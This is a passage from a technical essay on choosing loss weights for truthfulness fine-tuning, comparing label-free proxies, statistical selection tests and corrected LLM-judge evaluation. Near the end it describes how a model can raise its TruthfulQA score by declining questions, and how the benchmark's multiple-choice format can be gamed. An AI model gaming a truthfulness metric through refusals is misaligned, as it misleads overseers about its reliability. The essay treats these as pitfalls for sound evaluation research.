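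If the researcher knows roughly how accurate the teacher is, agreement still puts bounds on the student's accuracy. A student that agrees with the 80%-accurate teacher on 95% of questions differs from it on only 5%, so its accuracy must be between 75 and 85%. At 74% agreement, its accuracy could be anywhere from 54 to 94%. High agreement therefore means the student can't be much better than its teacher.

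Burns and colleagues measured how much performance is lost when the step at which to stop training is chosen without true labels. On language tasks, stopping at the step that scored best on true labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end, while stopping at the step that scored best on weak labels recovered about 5 points more. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which reply people prefer, stopping by true labels gained about 5 points over training to the end. These figures are slightly too high because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck.

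The selection rule mattered less with the confidence loss, which lets a student depart from its supervisor's labels. For students much stronger than their supervisors, the advantage of selecting with true labels instead of weak ones shrank from about 15 points to about 5. This is a reason to look for a training method that reduces how many errors the student copies before refining the rule for selecting among runs.

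Without the confidence loss, students often agreed with the supervisor more than the supervisor agreed with the truth, which is possible only if they shared some of its errors. The loss reduced this agreement, mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful settings, the student matched the true answers more often than its training labels. A researcher who tried several weights for this loss and picked the one with the highest agreement would probably have chosen λ = 0, discarding a loss that greatly improved the results.

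Human labels have the same weakness and can also be too inaccurate to separate good models. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, asked five people which of two blog posts was written by a man. The people were right on 60% of the test questions, and a fine-tuned model was right on about 80%. If labels are 60% accurate and their errors are independent of the models' errors, models that are 70% and 80% accurate agree with the labels on 54% and 56% of questions. A sweep would need thousands of questions to detect that difference reliably.

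A vote among several models can be an unreliable teacher when many of the models are related. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) combined answers from 13 question-answering systems, six of which were variants of one weak model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a standard method that estimates reliability from agreement ranked the six weak variants first, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.62 with the true one. Counting each family of related models as about one vote raised accuracy from 62.4% with a simple majority to 71.6%, but the same correction hurt accuracy when the largest family was also the best. Berti-Equille found no statistic that could tell the two situations apart without labels.

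All the models in a sweep share a base model, so they are one family. If the grid has four small weights and two large ones, scoring each model against the majority will tend to favour the small weights because there are more of them.

### Consistency across paraphrases and linked questions

True answers can't contradict one another. A researcher can ask each question in several wordings, add its negation and some questions that follow from it, and count the contradictions among the answers. The researcher hopes that false answers are scattered, so that a model with more of them contradicts itself more.

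A misconception produces consistent errors, so a consistency check can score a model that holds one above a more accurate model. Suppose we ask five questions about whether the colour red angers bulls, each in a plain and a negated form. A model that believes the misconception answers all ten questions falsely, but its answers agree in all five pairs. Another model gets eight of the ten right and makes its two mistakes in different pairs, so only three of its five pairs are consistent. The check gives the first model 100% and the second 60%, while their accuracies are 0% and 80%.

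Adding more paraphrases or negations doesn't fix this, because reversing every answer leaves the number of contradictions unchanged. Questions about related facts can help. If the model knows that bulls can't see red well, asking about their eyesight may expose a conflict with its belief about capes. But this works only if the model answers the eyesight question correctly, and it may hold a second misconception that is consistent with the first.

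Failing a consistency check is stronger evidence about truthfulness than passing one. Each contradictory pair contains at least one false answer, so if 40% of pairs are contradictory, at least 20% of the answers are false. A perfect score doesn't limit how many answers could be false, and a model can get one by declining every question.

Consistency is also a poor selection rule if the auxiliary loss already rewards it, because it then favours the largest weight in the sweep.

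### Whether internal properties can identify the truthful model

Burns and colleagues give a reason to keep looking for label-free measures. A strong model probably already knows a good deal about what is true, so the task is to find that knowledge rather than teach it. They suggest that the right behaviour should disagree with the supervisor when the supervisor is wrong, come naturally to the model so that little has to change, and be consistent. A researcher may be able to measure the last two without labels, but it is hard to see how to measure the first without knowing when the supervisor is wrong.

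The best results of this kind come from internal coherence maximisation (ICM), the method that Wen and colleagues introduced. It searches for a set of true/false labels with a high score on

λ × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the pretrained model can guess each label after seeing the others. The score is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives to each label. Labels that follow one concept the model understands, such as mathematical correctness, score higher than labels with no pattern.

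The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the existing labels, and fixes any contradiction. It keeps the change if the score improves. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the finished labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on true labels and on labels from GPT-4o, a commercial model.

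| Task | True labels | ICM | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, each answer judged true or false | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| School mathematics solutions | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Sex of a blog's author | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On a fourth task, choosing the more helpful and harmless reply, ICM scored 68.0% and training on ordinary human labels scored 65.5%. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those from true labels. They reran the method on a copy of the data with the labels deleted, and one member of the team reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

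This success seems to come mostly from mutual predictability rather than consistency. When Wen and colleagues removed the contradiction term, TruthfulQA accuracy fell only moderately. The term is still useful because without it, the search almost always gave every example in the helpfulness task the same label. Contrast-consistent search (CCS), an older method that looks in a model's activations for a direction along which contradictory statements get opposite scores, reached only 63.0% on TruthfulQA, even though the researchers used labels to pick the best layer and decide which end of the direction meant "true".

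ICM has its own weight, λ, which Wen and colleagues set without validation data. They always started at 50 and lowered it to 20 or 30 if the search rejected too many labels. Search speed was their proxy, and it has no obvious connection with truth. They say larger values usually give better labels, which someone presumably learned by checking labels against known answers on at least one task. The procedure resembles starting with a default from earlier experience and changing it when the search is too slow.

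A researcher could run ICM on unlabelled questions and choose the weight whose fine-tuned model agrees most with ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues didn't test this use. If the labels were 90% accurate, they would be a much better teacher than the one in the earlier example, but they could still share errors with the fine-tuned models. ICM's mistakes come from the pretrained model, and models fine-tuned from that same model may have kept them. Wen and colleagues found that ICM's labels work better as examples than equally accurate labels with random errors, and suspect that this is because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding. That fit would help training, but it would make the labels a less independent check.

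The method also fails if the concept the researcher wants isn't prominent in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem comparisons in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. That failure is acceptable for an arbitrary taste in poems, but in the case of truthfulness, some other concept, such as what most people believe, may be more prominent in the model than truth.

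Farquhar and colleagues made this objection to CCS in 2023, showing that it could detect whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt instead of whether it was true. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on Llama 3.1 models. Some methods used no labels and others learned from labels on a much easier task, but none performed reliably on any of the three challenges.

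The first challenge was a feature more prominent than truth. The researchers gave the model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and attributed one of the two, chosen at random, to a professor. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Another test asked whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles of many probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations.

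The second was an unbalanced training set. If most examples are of one kind, a method has few contrasts to learn from. Canavan and colleagues trained on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether the methods could detect malicious ones. They measured AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. Only the probe trained on an easier task scored above 0.75. On the mathematics problems, however, two unsupervised probes did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but much worse when every one was right.

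The third was a set of questions mixing mathematics with political questions that have no right answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the political questions, so nearly all the variation in scores would come from the mathematics. The mathematics contributed less than 60% of the variation for every method that didn't use true labels, and a method whose scores were spread identically over both would get 50%. Some of these methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but their confidence did not show which questions they could answer.

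Canavan and colleagues also tested two possible improvements. The first trained a probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss and an ordinary loss on labelled easy questions. The second combined many unsupervised predictors, in case at least one tracked truth. Both sometimes helped, but neither did so reliably, and the first adds another λ for the researcher to set.

These experiments probably overstate how well the unsupervised methods work. The researchers used labels to choose the layer for the probes and to decide which direction counted as true, and someone without labels can't do either. On the other hand, they tested prompts and probes, not fine-tuned models. They also replaced ICM with a prompting method that takes less compute, because its labels had been about as accurate as ICM's in earlier work. So the study doesn't show that ICM would fail on these datasets.

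ICM's result on TruthfulQA remains the best evidence for the hopeful view, because ICM found the truth there despite competition from popular misconceptions. It is less clear how far that result extends. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and Wen and colleagues couldn't check whether Llama's training data included it, though they give reasons to think that contamination doesn't explain their results overall. On balance, internal properties seem able to find truth when it is the most prominent distinction in the data, but a researcher can't use them to tell whether it is. Canavan and colleagues warn that if the method picked out political leaning instead, nothing in its output would reveal the mistake.

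### Accuracy on easy questions

The researcher can check the answers to easy questions, so this proxy contains some information about truth. They collect a few hundred such questions, score every model in the sweep on them, and keep the λ of the highest-scoring model. This assumes that whatever makes a model more accurate on easy questions also makes it more accurate on hard ones.

In Canavan and colleagues' experiment with computer commands, the successful probe was trained on statements about which of two numbers was larger. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a notion of truth learned from trivial statements carried over to a quite different task. On the 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while CCS reached 0.75 when half of its training examples were malicious. A λ chosen on easy questions may therefore be safer for a large model than for a small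 one.

One weakness of an easy question set is that good models all score close to 100% on it. In Berti-Equille's results, two small models from different developers each scored 98.1% on SciQ, a set of grade-school science questions, but 74% and 50% on TruthfulQA. Models that differ only in λ will probably have closer scores on easy questions than models from different developers do.

The other weakness is that the true answer to nearly all easy questions is also the popular one, so a model that reports popular beliefs gets the same score as one that reports the truth. The researcher can improve the set by adding questions that are easy to check but often answered wrongly, such as questions about commonly misquoted lines, which anyone can look up in the original text. A few dozen of these may be more useful than several hundred questions about capital cities.

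Easy questions are more useful for ruling weights out than for choosing one. If a model's accuracy on them falls from 97% to 84% as λ rises, it has become worse at questions it could answer before, and claimed gains on harder questions don't make that acceptable.

### Tasks with planted answers

A researcher can also build questions that contain a known pressure toward a false answer, such as the mathematics problems with a professor's opinion. The correct solution is known and the opinion is random, so the drop in accuracy when the professor is wrong measures how far the model follows the professor. The researcher then chooses the λ with the smallest drop, provided accuracy on the unmodified problems hasn't fallen too.

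This proxy separates truth from a competing feature, which easy questions usually can't do. It assumes that a model unaffected by the planted feature will also be unaffected by natural ones. Canavan and colleagues' results show that the test depends heavily on which feature is planted. Besides the professor, they tried adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution in each pair, and rewriting one in a different tense. Most methods stayed within 5 percentage points of their normal accuracy with the punctuation and within 2 with the tense. A researcher who planted only changes of tense would have approved nearly all of them, including methods that lost more than 10 points with the professor.

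A planted misconception would imitate the truthfulness problem more closely. The researcher could invent facts about a fictional town, put a false version in twenty of the training documents and the true version in two that the text presents as official records, and then ask the trained models about the town. The researcher would know the true answers, having invented them. Varying the number of documents from fact to fact would show how much repetition it takes before the model gives the false answer.

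Planted tests become less useful the more a researcher tunes on them. After many rounds of adjustment, the chosen λ may produce a model that rejects claims attributed to professors but is no more truthful otherwise. It helps to use several kinds of planted test and keep at least one out of the selection. If the model trained with the chosen λ does much worse on the reserved kind, it has learned something specific to the tests used for selection.

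### A weight fixed in advance

The last option is to choose λ before seeing any results, using an earlier paper, a smaller model or a different dataset. This assumes that the weight has roughly the same effect in the new setting.

Burns and colleagues, for example, tuned their confidence loss on only eight of their 22 language datasets and without their largest model. The loss still improved results on most of the 22, though it made some worse. So a weight can carry over, at least when the datasets have a similar format and the models belong to the same family. Choosing the weight on the small models required true labels, but only for tasks that already had them.

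Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a related proposal to choose the settings that do best across all the domains of another labelled dataset. They note that its validity depends on how closely the two datasets are related. In truthfulness work, a researcher could choose λ on one public benchmark and report results on another. The benchmarks will not match perfectly, but this method uses real truth labels to choose λ without using the final test data.

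A borrowed λ can have a different effect if the new code averages or sums the losses differently, so it is safer to carry over the effective weight or a limit on the auxiliary loss.

The researcher also needs to know how the earlier paper chose λ. If it chose λ by TruthfulQA score, anyone who borrows that value and reports a TruthfulQA score is also relying on oracle selection. A weight chosen for an unrelated reason, even a round number like 1, doesn't have this problem.

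Another advantage of a fixed weight is that its only risk is a poor initial guess. Using agreement or consistency to choose the weight can lead a researcher to pick a worse model.

### When the proxies disagree

Counting how many proxies favour each weight is a bad way to settle a disagreement, because the proxies aren't independent. Fallible human labels, easy questions and consistency can all favour a model that confidently repeats popular beliefs, so three votes for the same λ may amount to one. It makes more sense to use the proxies to reject weights, since a failed check usually says more than a passed one:

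1. Before training, write down a default λ and the worst acceptable result on each check.
2. Reject every weight whose models fail a check by more than the difference between seeds.
3. Among the remaining weights, use the one closest to the default, even if another scores slightly better.

In a made-up sweep, the teacher is about 80% accurate and the default weight is 0.1. The researcher requires at least 95% on easy questions, at most 15% contradictory pairs, and at least 65% on planted questions where the professor is wrong.

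| λ | Agreement with teacher | Easy questions | Contradictory pairs | Planted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 96% | 97% | 12% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 97% | 10% | 71% |
| 0.3 | 79% | 96% | 9% | 74% |
| 1 | 66% | 84% | 3% | 76% |

Selecting by agreement would give λ = 0.03, while selecting by consistency or the planted questions would give λ = 1. A majority vote would therefore choose λ = 1, even though the model then scores 13 points lower on questions it used to answer correctly. Under the rule, 0.03 fails on the planted questions and 1 fails on the easy ones, which leaves 0.1 and 0.3. The researcher uses 0.1. The rule sets no minimum for agreement because low agreement may be a good sign. However, the 96% agreement at λ = 0.03 shows that the model is at most about 84% accurate there.

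If the two remaining models give the same answers to nearly every question, the choice between them hardly matters. If they differ on many, the researcher should report results for both weights or pay to have some of the disputed questions checked. Berti-Equille found that 20 labelled questions were enough to pick a single model that beat every label-free way of combining the 13 systems on three of four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. Models in a sweep are more alike than those systems were, so separating them will probably take more labels.

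If no weight passes every check, the auxiliary loss has failed the criteria the researcher set. The sensible choices are to leave it out or change the method, rather than relax the limits until a weight passes.

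## Choosing a weight with a small set of truth labels

A few hundred carefully checked answers measure truth directly on the questions that matter, which no proxy does. With that many labels, a researcher can tell which of two loss weights gave the more truthful model if the difference is large. They can also test whether a model stays under a limit on false answers, which often takes fewer labels.

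### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose two models, trained at different values of λ, answer the same n questions. Let d be the share of questions on which exactly one of them is right, and Δ the true difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researcher needs about

n = 7.84 × d/Δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

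| Exactly one model right (d) | 3-point difference | 5-point difference | 10-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | 160 | impossible |
| 10% | 870 | 310 | 80 |
| 20% | 1,740 | 630 | 160 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 940 | 240 |

With 300 labels and d = 20%, the smallest difference the researcher can reliably detect is about 7 points. A 3-point gap between neighbouring weights is too small to detect reliably unless the two models give nearly the same answers. Testing each model on its own questions would take far more questions, about 1,500 per model to detect a 5-point difference at accuracies near 60%.

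Before buying any labels, the researcher can put an upper bound on d, the share of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, because it can't exceed the share on which their answers differ. If the models differ on 8% of questions, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes at most about 250 labels, and a difference of more than 8 points is impossible.

A multiple-choice test needs fewer labels than written answers do, because one answer key scores every model in the sweep, while someone has to judge each model's written answers separately. The formula compares two trained models rather than two weights, so it doesn't account for differences between seeds.

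### Which questions to check first

To rank two models, the researcher only has to check the questions they answer differently, because the others don't affect the ranking. If the models differ on 25% of 630 questions, the researcher checks about 160 and gets the same estimated difference between the models as checking all 630 would give. With written answers, the researcher also needs a rule for deciding when two answers make the same claims. If the rule ignores small additions, the researcher will miss a false detail that only one model adds.

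Disputed questions are usually harder than average, so they give a biased estimate of how often a model is wrong overall. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 questions and checks all 250 disputed ones, plus a random 150 of the other 750. One model gives false answers to 100 of the disputed questions and 15 of the random 150. The raw rate is 115 out of 400, or 29%. But each of the random 150 represents five of the 750, so the correct estimate is (100 + 15 × 5)/1,000, or 17.5%. If the limit were 20%, a researcher who used the raw rate would reject a model that probably meets it.

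Checking the answers the model is least sure of first is worse for truthfulness, because a model can be very confident in a popular misconception. Those errors would be checked last, and if the checker never reaches them, reweighting the checked answers cannot correct the estimate.

### Testing each weight against a limit

A researcher who needs at most 20% of answers to be false doesn't have to rank the weights. *Learn then Test* (2021) turns a requirement like this into a statistical test for each candidate setting, and Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, give a book-length account of the method. The test starts by assuming that the model breaks the limit and looks for evidence against that. If the observed rate is below the limit, Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value

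p = exp(−2n × gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the limit and the observed rate. This is an upper bound on the probability that a model over the limit would score this well by luck.

If 36 of 300 randomly chosen answers are false, the rate is 12%, the gap is 0.08 and p is 0.021. That passes at the 5% level if the researcher tests only this model. But if five models all break the limit and each gets its own 5% test, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 25%. There are two standard ways to keep the total at 5%:

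- An equal split gives each of the five weights a 1% level, so p = 0.021 fails.
- A fixed order tests the weights one after another, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The same result passes if this weight came first. Approving any bad model requires passing the first bad one in the order, which happens at most 5% of the time.

With 400 labels and the same 12% rate, p falls to 0.006 and the weight passes either way.

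The researcher has to fix the order of testing before seeing any of these labels. The order could start at the default weight and move outward, or follow the proxies. *Learn then Test* shows that any order keeps the guarantee, but a bad one can waste the labels, because an excellent weight in second place never gets tested if the first one fails. As a compromise, the researcher can start from several points in the grid and divide the error budget among them. With two starting points, each gets 2.5%, and p = 0.021 still passes at either one.

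Hoeffding's inequality works for any loss between 0 and 1, so it is more cautious than necessary when every answer is either true or false. Farzaneh and Simeone mention exact binomial probabilities as a more powerful choice for this case. The exact p-value for 36 false answers in 300 is about 0.0002, which also passes under an equal split. For 18 in 150, it is 0.007. With 300 labels, a model that answers falsely 12% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of passing the Hoeffding test at the 5% level and about a 98% chance of passing the exact test.

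The procedure guarantees that it will approve a model over the limit at most 5% of the time. It doesn't guarantee that the approved weight is the best one or that its true rate is 12%. If several weights pass, the researcher can choose among them by any criterion without weakening the guarantee. A model that declines every question passes easily, so the obvious choice is the weight whose model declines the fewest questions.

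Farzaneh and Simeone designed their method for settings that a developer can change after training, such as the sampling temperature, because retraining a large model for every candidate is usually too expensive. The method also works for a sweep of loss weights if each finished model counts as a candidate. The guarantee then covers only that model, so a new run at the same λ with another seed needs a new test. They give one small example with a training weight, the penalty in logistic regression. When they chose the weight with the fewest errors on the labelled data, the model's error rate exceeded a 20% limit more often than the allowed 10% of the time, while choosing with the tests kept violations within that allowance.

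### Checking one answer at a time

Approving a good model may take fewer than 300 labels. But a researcher who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every label, and stops as soon as it drops below 5%, will approve bad models too often. A test built as a series of bets avoids this problem. *Conformal Calibration* (2025) explains the idea with a roulette wheel, which isn't fair if you can make money on average by betting on it.

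The bet is that the model's false-answer rate is below 20%. The stake starts at 1. Each true answer multiplies it by 1.1 and each false answer multiplies it by 0.6. At a rate of 20%, the average factor is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the stake stays the same on average. At higher rates it shrinks on average. The model passes if the stake reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error level. If the model's rate is above 20%, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the researcher checks.

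A model with a true rate of 12% reaches 20 after about 130 labels on average, and one with a true rate of 5% needs about 46. If five weights share the error budget equally, the target rises to 100 and the 12% model needs about 200 labels. An exact test of fixed size needs roughly 140 labels for an 80% chance of passing the 12% model. Betting therefore saves few labels if the model is as good as the researcher expected, but more if it is much better. It also doesn't require the researcher to guess the true rate in advance. The factors 1.1 and 0.6 work best for a rate of 12%, and practical versions adjust them as the answers come in.

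The researcher can also choose which model's answers to check next. In Farzaneh and Simeone's adaptive version, most checks go to the model with the largest stake among those that haven't passed. The rest go to models picked at random, so that a bad start doesn't rule out a good model. They tested it on 20 configurations of a program that schedules wireless traffic, where each check was one simulated episode. With a quarter of the checks assigned at random, the adaptive method took about 335 rounds to approve half as many configurations as the uniform method approved in all 2,000. Under a looser error criterion, it took about 150 rounds. They also report that the uniform method needed all 2,000 rounds to reach the same level in the second case. That is hard to believe, because the level is only half of the uniform method's own final total, so the real saving must be smaller.

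For truthfulness, adaptive checking helps only with written answers. With multiple-choice questions, the same answer key scores every model, so choosing which models to check saves no labeling work.

### Adding an automatic judge

A language model can judge thousands of answers cheaply, but its verdicts are biased. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to measure the judge's systematic error, then subtracts that error from the judge's estimate (*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2026). Suppose the judge marks 9% of 5,000 answers false. On 300 randomly chosen answers that people also check, the judge marks 8% false and the people mark 12%. The judge undercounts false answers by 4 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 13%.

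The guarantee therefore holds even if the judge is badly biased, as long as the true labels are a random sample of the same answers. Its verdicts still need correcting, however. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated how often one model's answers beat another's. With a strongly biased judge, the 90% confidence intervals from raw verdicts never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 90% of the time.

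How many labels the judge saves depends on how erratic its errors are. TruthfulQA's automatic judge disagreed with people on 4 to 10% of answers. Suppose that its errors are balanced between the two directions, that judged answers are plentiful and that the true false-answer rate is 12%. At a 4% error rate, the correction cuts the number of true labels needed for a given precision by about 62%. At 10%, it cuts it by only 5%. Giving the judge about half weight raises that saving to 28%:

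estimate = true rate on the labelled answers + ρ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled answers)

Setting ρ = 1 applies the full correction, and setting ρ = 0 ignores the judge. The estimate is unbiased for every value of ρ, so a poor choice only makes it less precise.

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, choose ρ automatically. Their method runs a separate bet for each of several values of ρ between 0 and 1 and gives more weight to the values whose stakes have grown most. In a simulation, ρ settled near 0.9 for a judge that was right 99% of the time, 0.5 for one right 90% of the time, and 0, where the method relies only on the true labels, for one right 70% of the time.

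They also tried the method on language models, with 100 to 300 true labels. The task was to find the smallest compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that lost at most 10% of its performance on a set of trivia questions. With a good 70-billion-parameter judge, the method approved smaller versions than a test using only the true labels did. With a heavily compressed judge, it did about as well as that test. The proof that the method never needs more labels than the alternatives holds only when the researcher tolerates only a very small chance of error, so it may not apply at 5%.

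The largest reported reduction in true labels comes from Farzaneh and Simeone's wireless task. With 80 true labels per configuration, the corrected method (at ρ = 1) approved 94% of the good configurations, compared with 59% for true labels alone. The adaptive method's results stayed close to those of the corrected method after fewer than 50 labels. With true labels alone, the test still missed more than 20% of the good configurations at 2,000 labels.

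But the judge in that experiment was simulated. Farzaneh and Simeone computed its verdicts from the true outcomes, moving each a tenth of the way toward the average and adding a small constant error for each configuration. With these verdicts, the correction removes 99% of the variance. With a real judge that has a 4% error rate, it would remove about 62% by the calculation above, so the savings in truthfulness research are likely to be much smaller.

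The researcher also needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each model. Changing λ can change how long a model's answers are or how much they hedge, and the judge may be more lenient with some styles. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same error correction to two models can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the verdicts uncorrected. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. A shared correction put it 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another, and neither confidence interval included zero.

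Separate corrections did better but still performed poorly. One gave intervals too wide to be useful. The other, a version of prediction-powered inference, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. Three of its four intervals missed the true value. The judges were poor at this task. Fiedler measures them with Youden's J, which is the share of correct answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. On Gemma's biology answers, the two judges scored 0.09 and 0.18. Fiedler recommends estimating J for every model first and making weaker claims when it is low.

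Models in a sweep share a base model, so the judge's errors probably vary less between them than between Gemma and Qwen, but confirming this requires labels from each model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) suggests using those labels more efficiently by choosing how many go to correct answers and how many to false ones. If only 12% of a model's answers are false, a random sample of 100 contains about 12 false answers, too few to show how often the judge misses one. The paper's correction uses separate error rates for correct and false answers, so an uneven mix doesn't bias it.

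### When the labelled questions differ from the real ones

Farzaneh and Simeone's guarantees all assume that the labelled questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model will face in use. They list the failure of this assumption as an open problem. Suppose a model gives false answers to 40% of questions that involve a popular misconception and to 9% of ordinary questions. If misconceptions make up 10% of the labelled set, the measured rate is about 12%, and the model passes a 20% limit. If they make up 40% of what users ask, the rate in use is over 21%. Collecting 3,000 more labels from the same source would make the researcher more confident in the 12% figure without bringing it closer to the rate in use.

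The researcher can correct the judge's bias because the labelled set contains both the judge's verdict and the true label for each answer. The set doesn't show how the model does on kinds of question it doesn't contain. If it has the same kinds of question as real use but in different proportions, the researcher can estimate the rate for each kind and weight it by how often users ask that kind. Drawing the questions for labelling at random from real use is simpler.

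*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows how to use the old labels to correct a judge's results on new questions. The method assumes that the judge's chance of error depends only on whether an answer is right, so that its error rates stay the same on the new questions. Fiedler's results give reason to doubt this assumption, which the paper calls mild and realistic. For the same judge and the same model, J was 0.64 on mathematics and 0.18 on biology, so the error rates depended on the subject. The correction also divides by J, so at 0.18 an error of 1 point in the measured share of answers the judge marks right becomes an error of more than 5 points in the estimate.

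### Labels for selection or for training

The same few hundred labels could go into the training data instead. No experiment seems to have compared the two uses in truthfulness tuning. The nearest evidence comes from Berti-Equille's study of 13 question-answering systems, which involved no fine-tuning. Twenty labels were enough to pick a very good system. But when the method that combined the systems was given true answers for 1 to 20% of the questions, its accuracy on the remaining questions changed by at most 2 percentage points on any benchmark.

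Using the labels to tune a numerical setting worked less well than using them to pick a system. The method had a threshold for deciding which systems to treat as related. On MMLU, choosing the threshold with 2, 5 or 10 labels gave accuracies of 60.0, 63.7 and 66.9%, all below the 71.3% from a rule that used no labels. Tuning beat the rule only with about 40 or more labels. A loss weight is more like this threshold than like a choice between 13 quite different systems, so a handful of labels could easily lead to a worse λ than the default.

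Training on a few hundred examples can have an effect, as Azarbal and colleagues' 300 corrective examples did once they had extra weight. But that weight is itself a λ that someone has to choose. A model may also memorise the answers it trains on, so those labels can no longer be used to test whether the training worked.

The gain from selection depends on how much the models in the sweep differ. If they are all within 3 points of one another, perfect selection gains at most 3 points over an arbitrary choice, and 300 labels will often fail to identify the best model. The labels may then be more useful as training data. But if one weight produces a model 20 points worse than the others, about 60 labels are enough to detect it, even at d = 30%.

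A researcher with 300 labels could therefore use 60 to find any weights that work very badly. If the remaining models are too close to rank, the researcher can use those 60 labels and another 90 in a final round of training. The researcher can then use the last 150, drawn at random and kept only for this purpose, in an exact test of whether the final model's false-answer rate is below the 20% limit. A model with a true rate of 12% has about an 80% chance of passing.

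## Overfitting the weight to the benchmark

A researcher who picks λ by its TruthfulQA score and then reports that score makes two errors. The first is to ignore that the best of many scores is partly due to luck. The second is to assume that a higher TruthfulQA score means the model is more truthful in general. The chosen weight may suit the benchmark's answer format, its style of misconception, its automatic judge or its acceptance of "No comment" as a true answer, and the model may be no more truthful anywhere else. Testing on new questions of the same kind would reveal the first error but not the second, because those questions would share the benchmark's peculiarities.

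### The best of many runs

At 60% accuracy, a score on TruthfulQA's 817 questions has a standard error of 1.7 points. If a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their errors are independent, the highest score will be on average 1.87 standard errors above 60%, or about 63.2%. A researcher who reports that score overstates the model's accuracy by about 3.2 points, entirely because of chance.

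Assuming that errors are independent across runs overstates the expected excess in a sweep, because models with the same base mostly miss the same questions. If the benchmark happens to suit the base model, every score rises together and the ranking stays the same. Only chance differences between runs affect which weight is chosen. With a correlation of 0.7 between the errors of different runs, the expected excess is √0.3 times as large as it would be with independent errors, or about 1.75 points.

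A researcher can estimate the excess from d, the share of questions on which exactly one of two models is right:

expected excess ≈ m × √(d/2n)

Here n is the number of questions, and m is 1.16 for the best of 5 settings, 1.54 for the best of 10 and 1.87 for the best of 20. At 60% accuracy, a correlation of 0.7 means d is about 14%. If d is only 5%, the score of the best of 20 settings is about 1 point too high.

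The table gives the expected excess in percentage points. Its last column is for a quarter of the benchmark.

| Settings tried | Independent errors, 817 questions | Correlation 0.7, 817 questions | Correlation 0.7, 204 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| 50 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.7 |

These figures assume that all 20 settings are equally good. If their true accuracies differ, the best score reflects both luck and a better setting. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.94 points, equal to the run-specific noise in the correlated case. The best score is then about 2.5 points above the average, and half of that gap is real. Subtracting the full 1.75 points would be too much, but it gives a cautious first estimate.

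The excess distorts a comparison most when the baseline was tuned less. Comparing the best of 20 settings with a single run of an equally good baseline gives an expected apparent gain of about 1.75 points. Retraining at the chosen λ with new seeds removes the luck from the seed, but luck from the choice of questions can remain, so the retrained models also need to be tested on new questions.

### What TruthfulQA rewards besides truth

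The easiest way to raise the truth score through λ without adding knowledge is to make the model decline more questions. Suppose a model gives an informative answer to every question and 60% of its answers are true. A higher penalty for wrong answers then makes it decline a random tenth of the questions. TruthfulQA counts refusals as true, so the truth score rises from 60% to 64%, while the share of answers that are both true and informative falls from 60% to 54%.

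The original multiple-choice version has a different weakness. Many of the reference answers are paraphrases of one another, because they were meant for checking written answers. Only one option is correct, so two options that mean the same thing must both be wrong, and a model can rule them out without knowing the subject. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the questions, and a working version got about two-thirds right.

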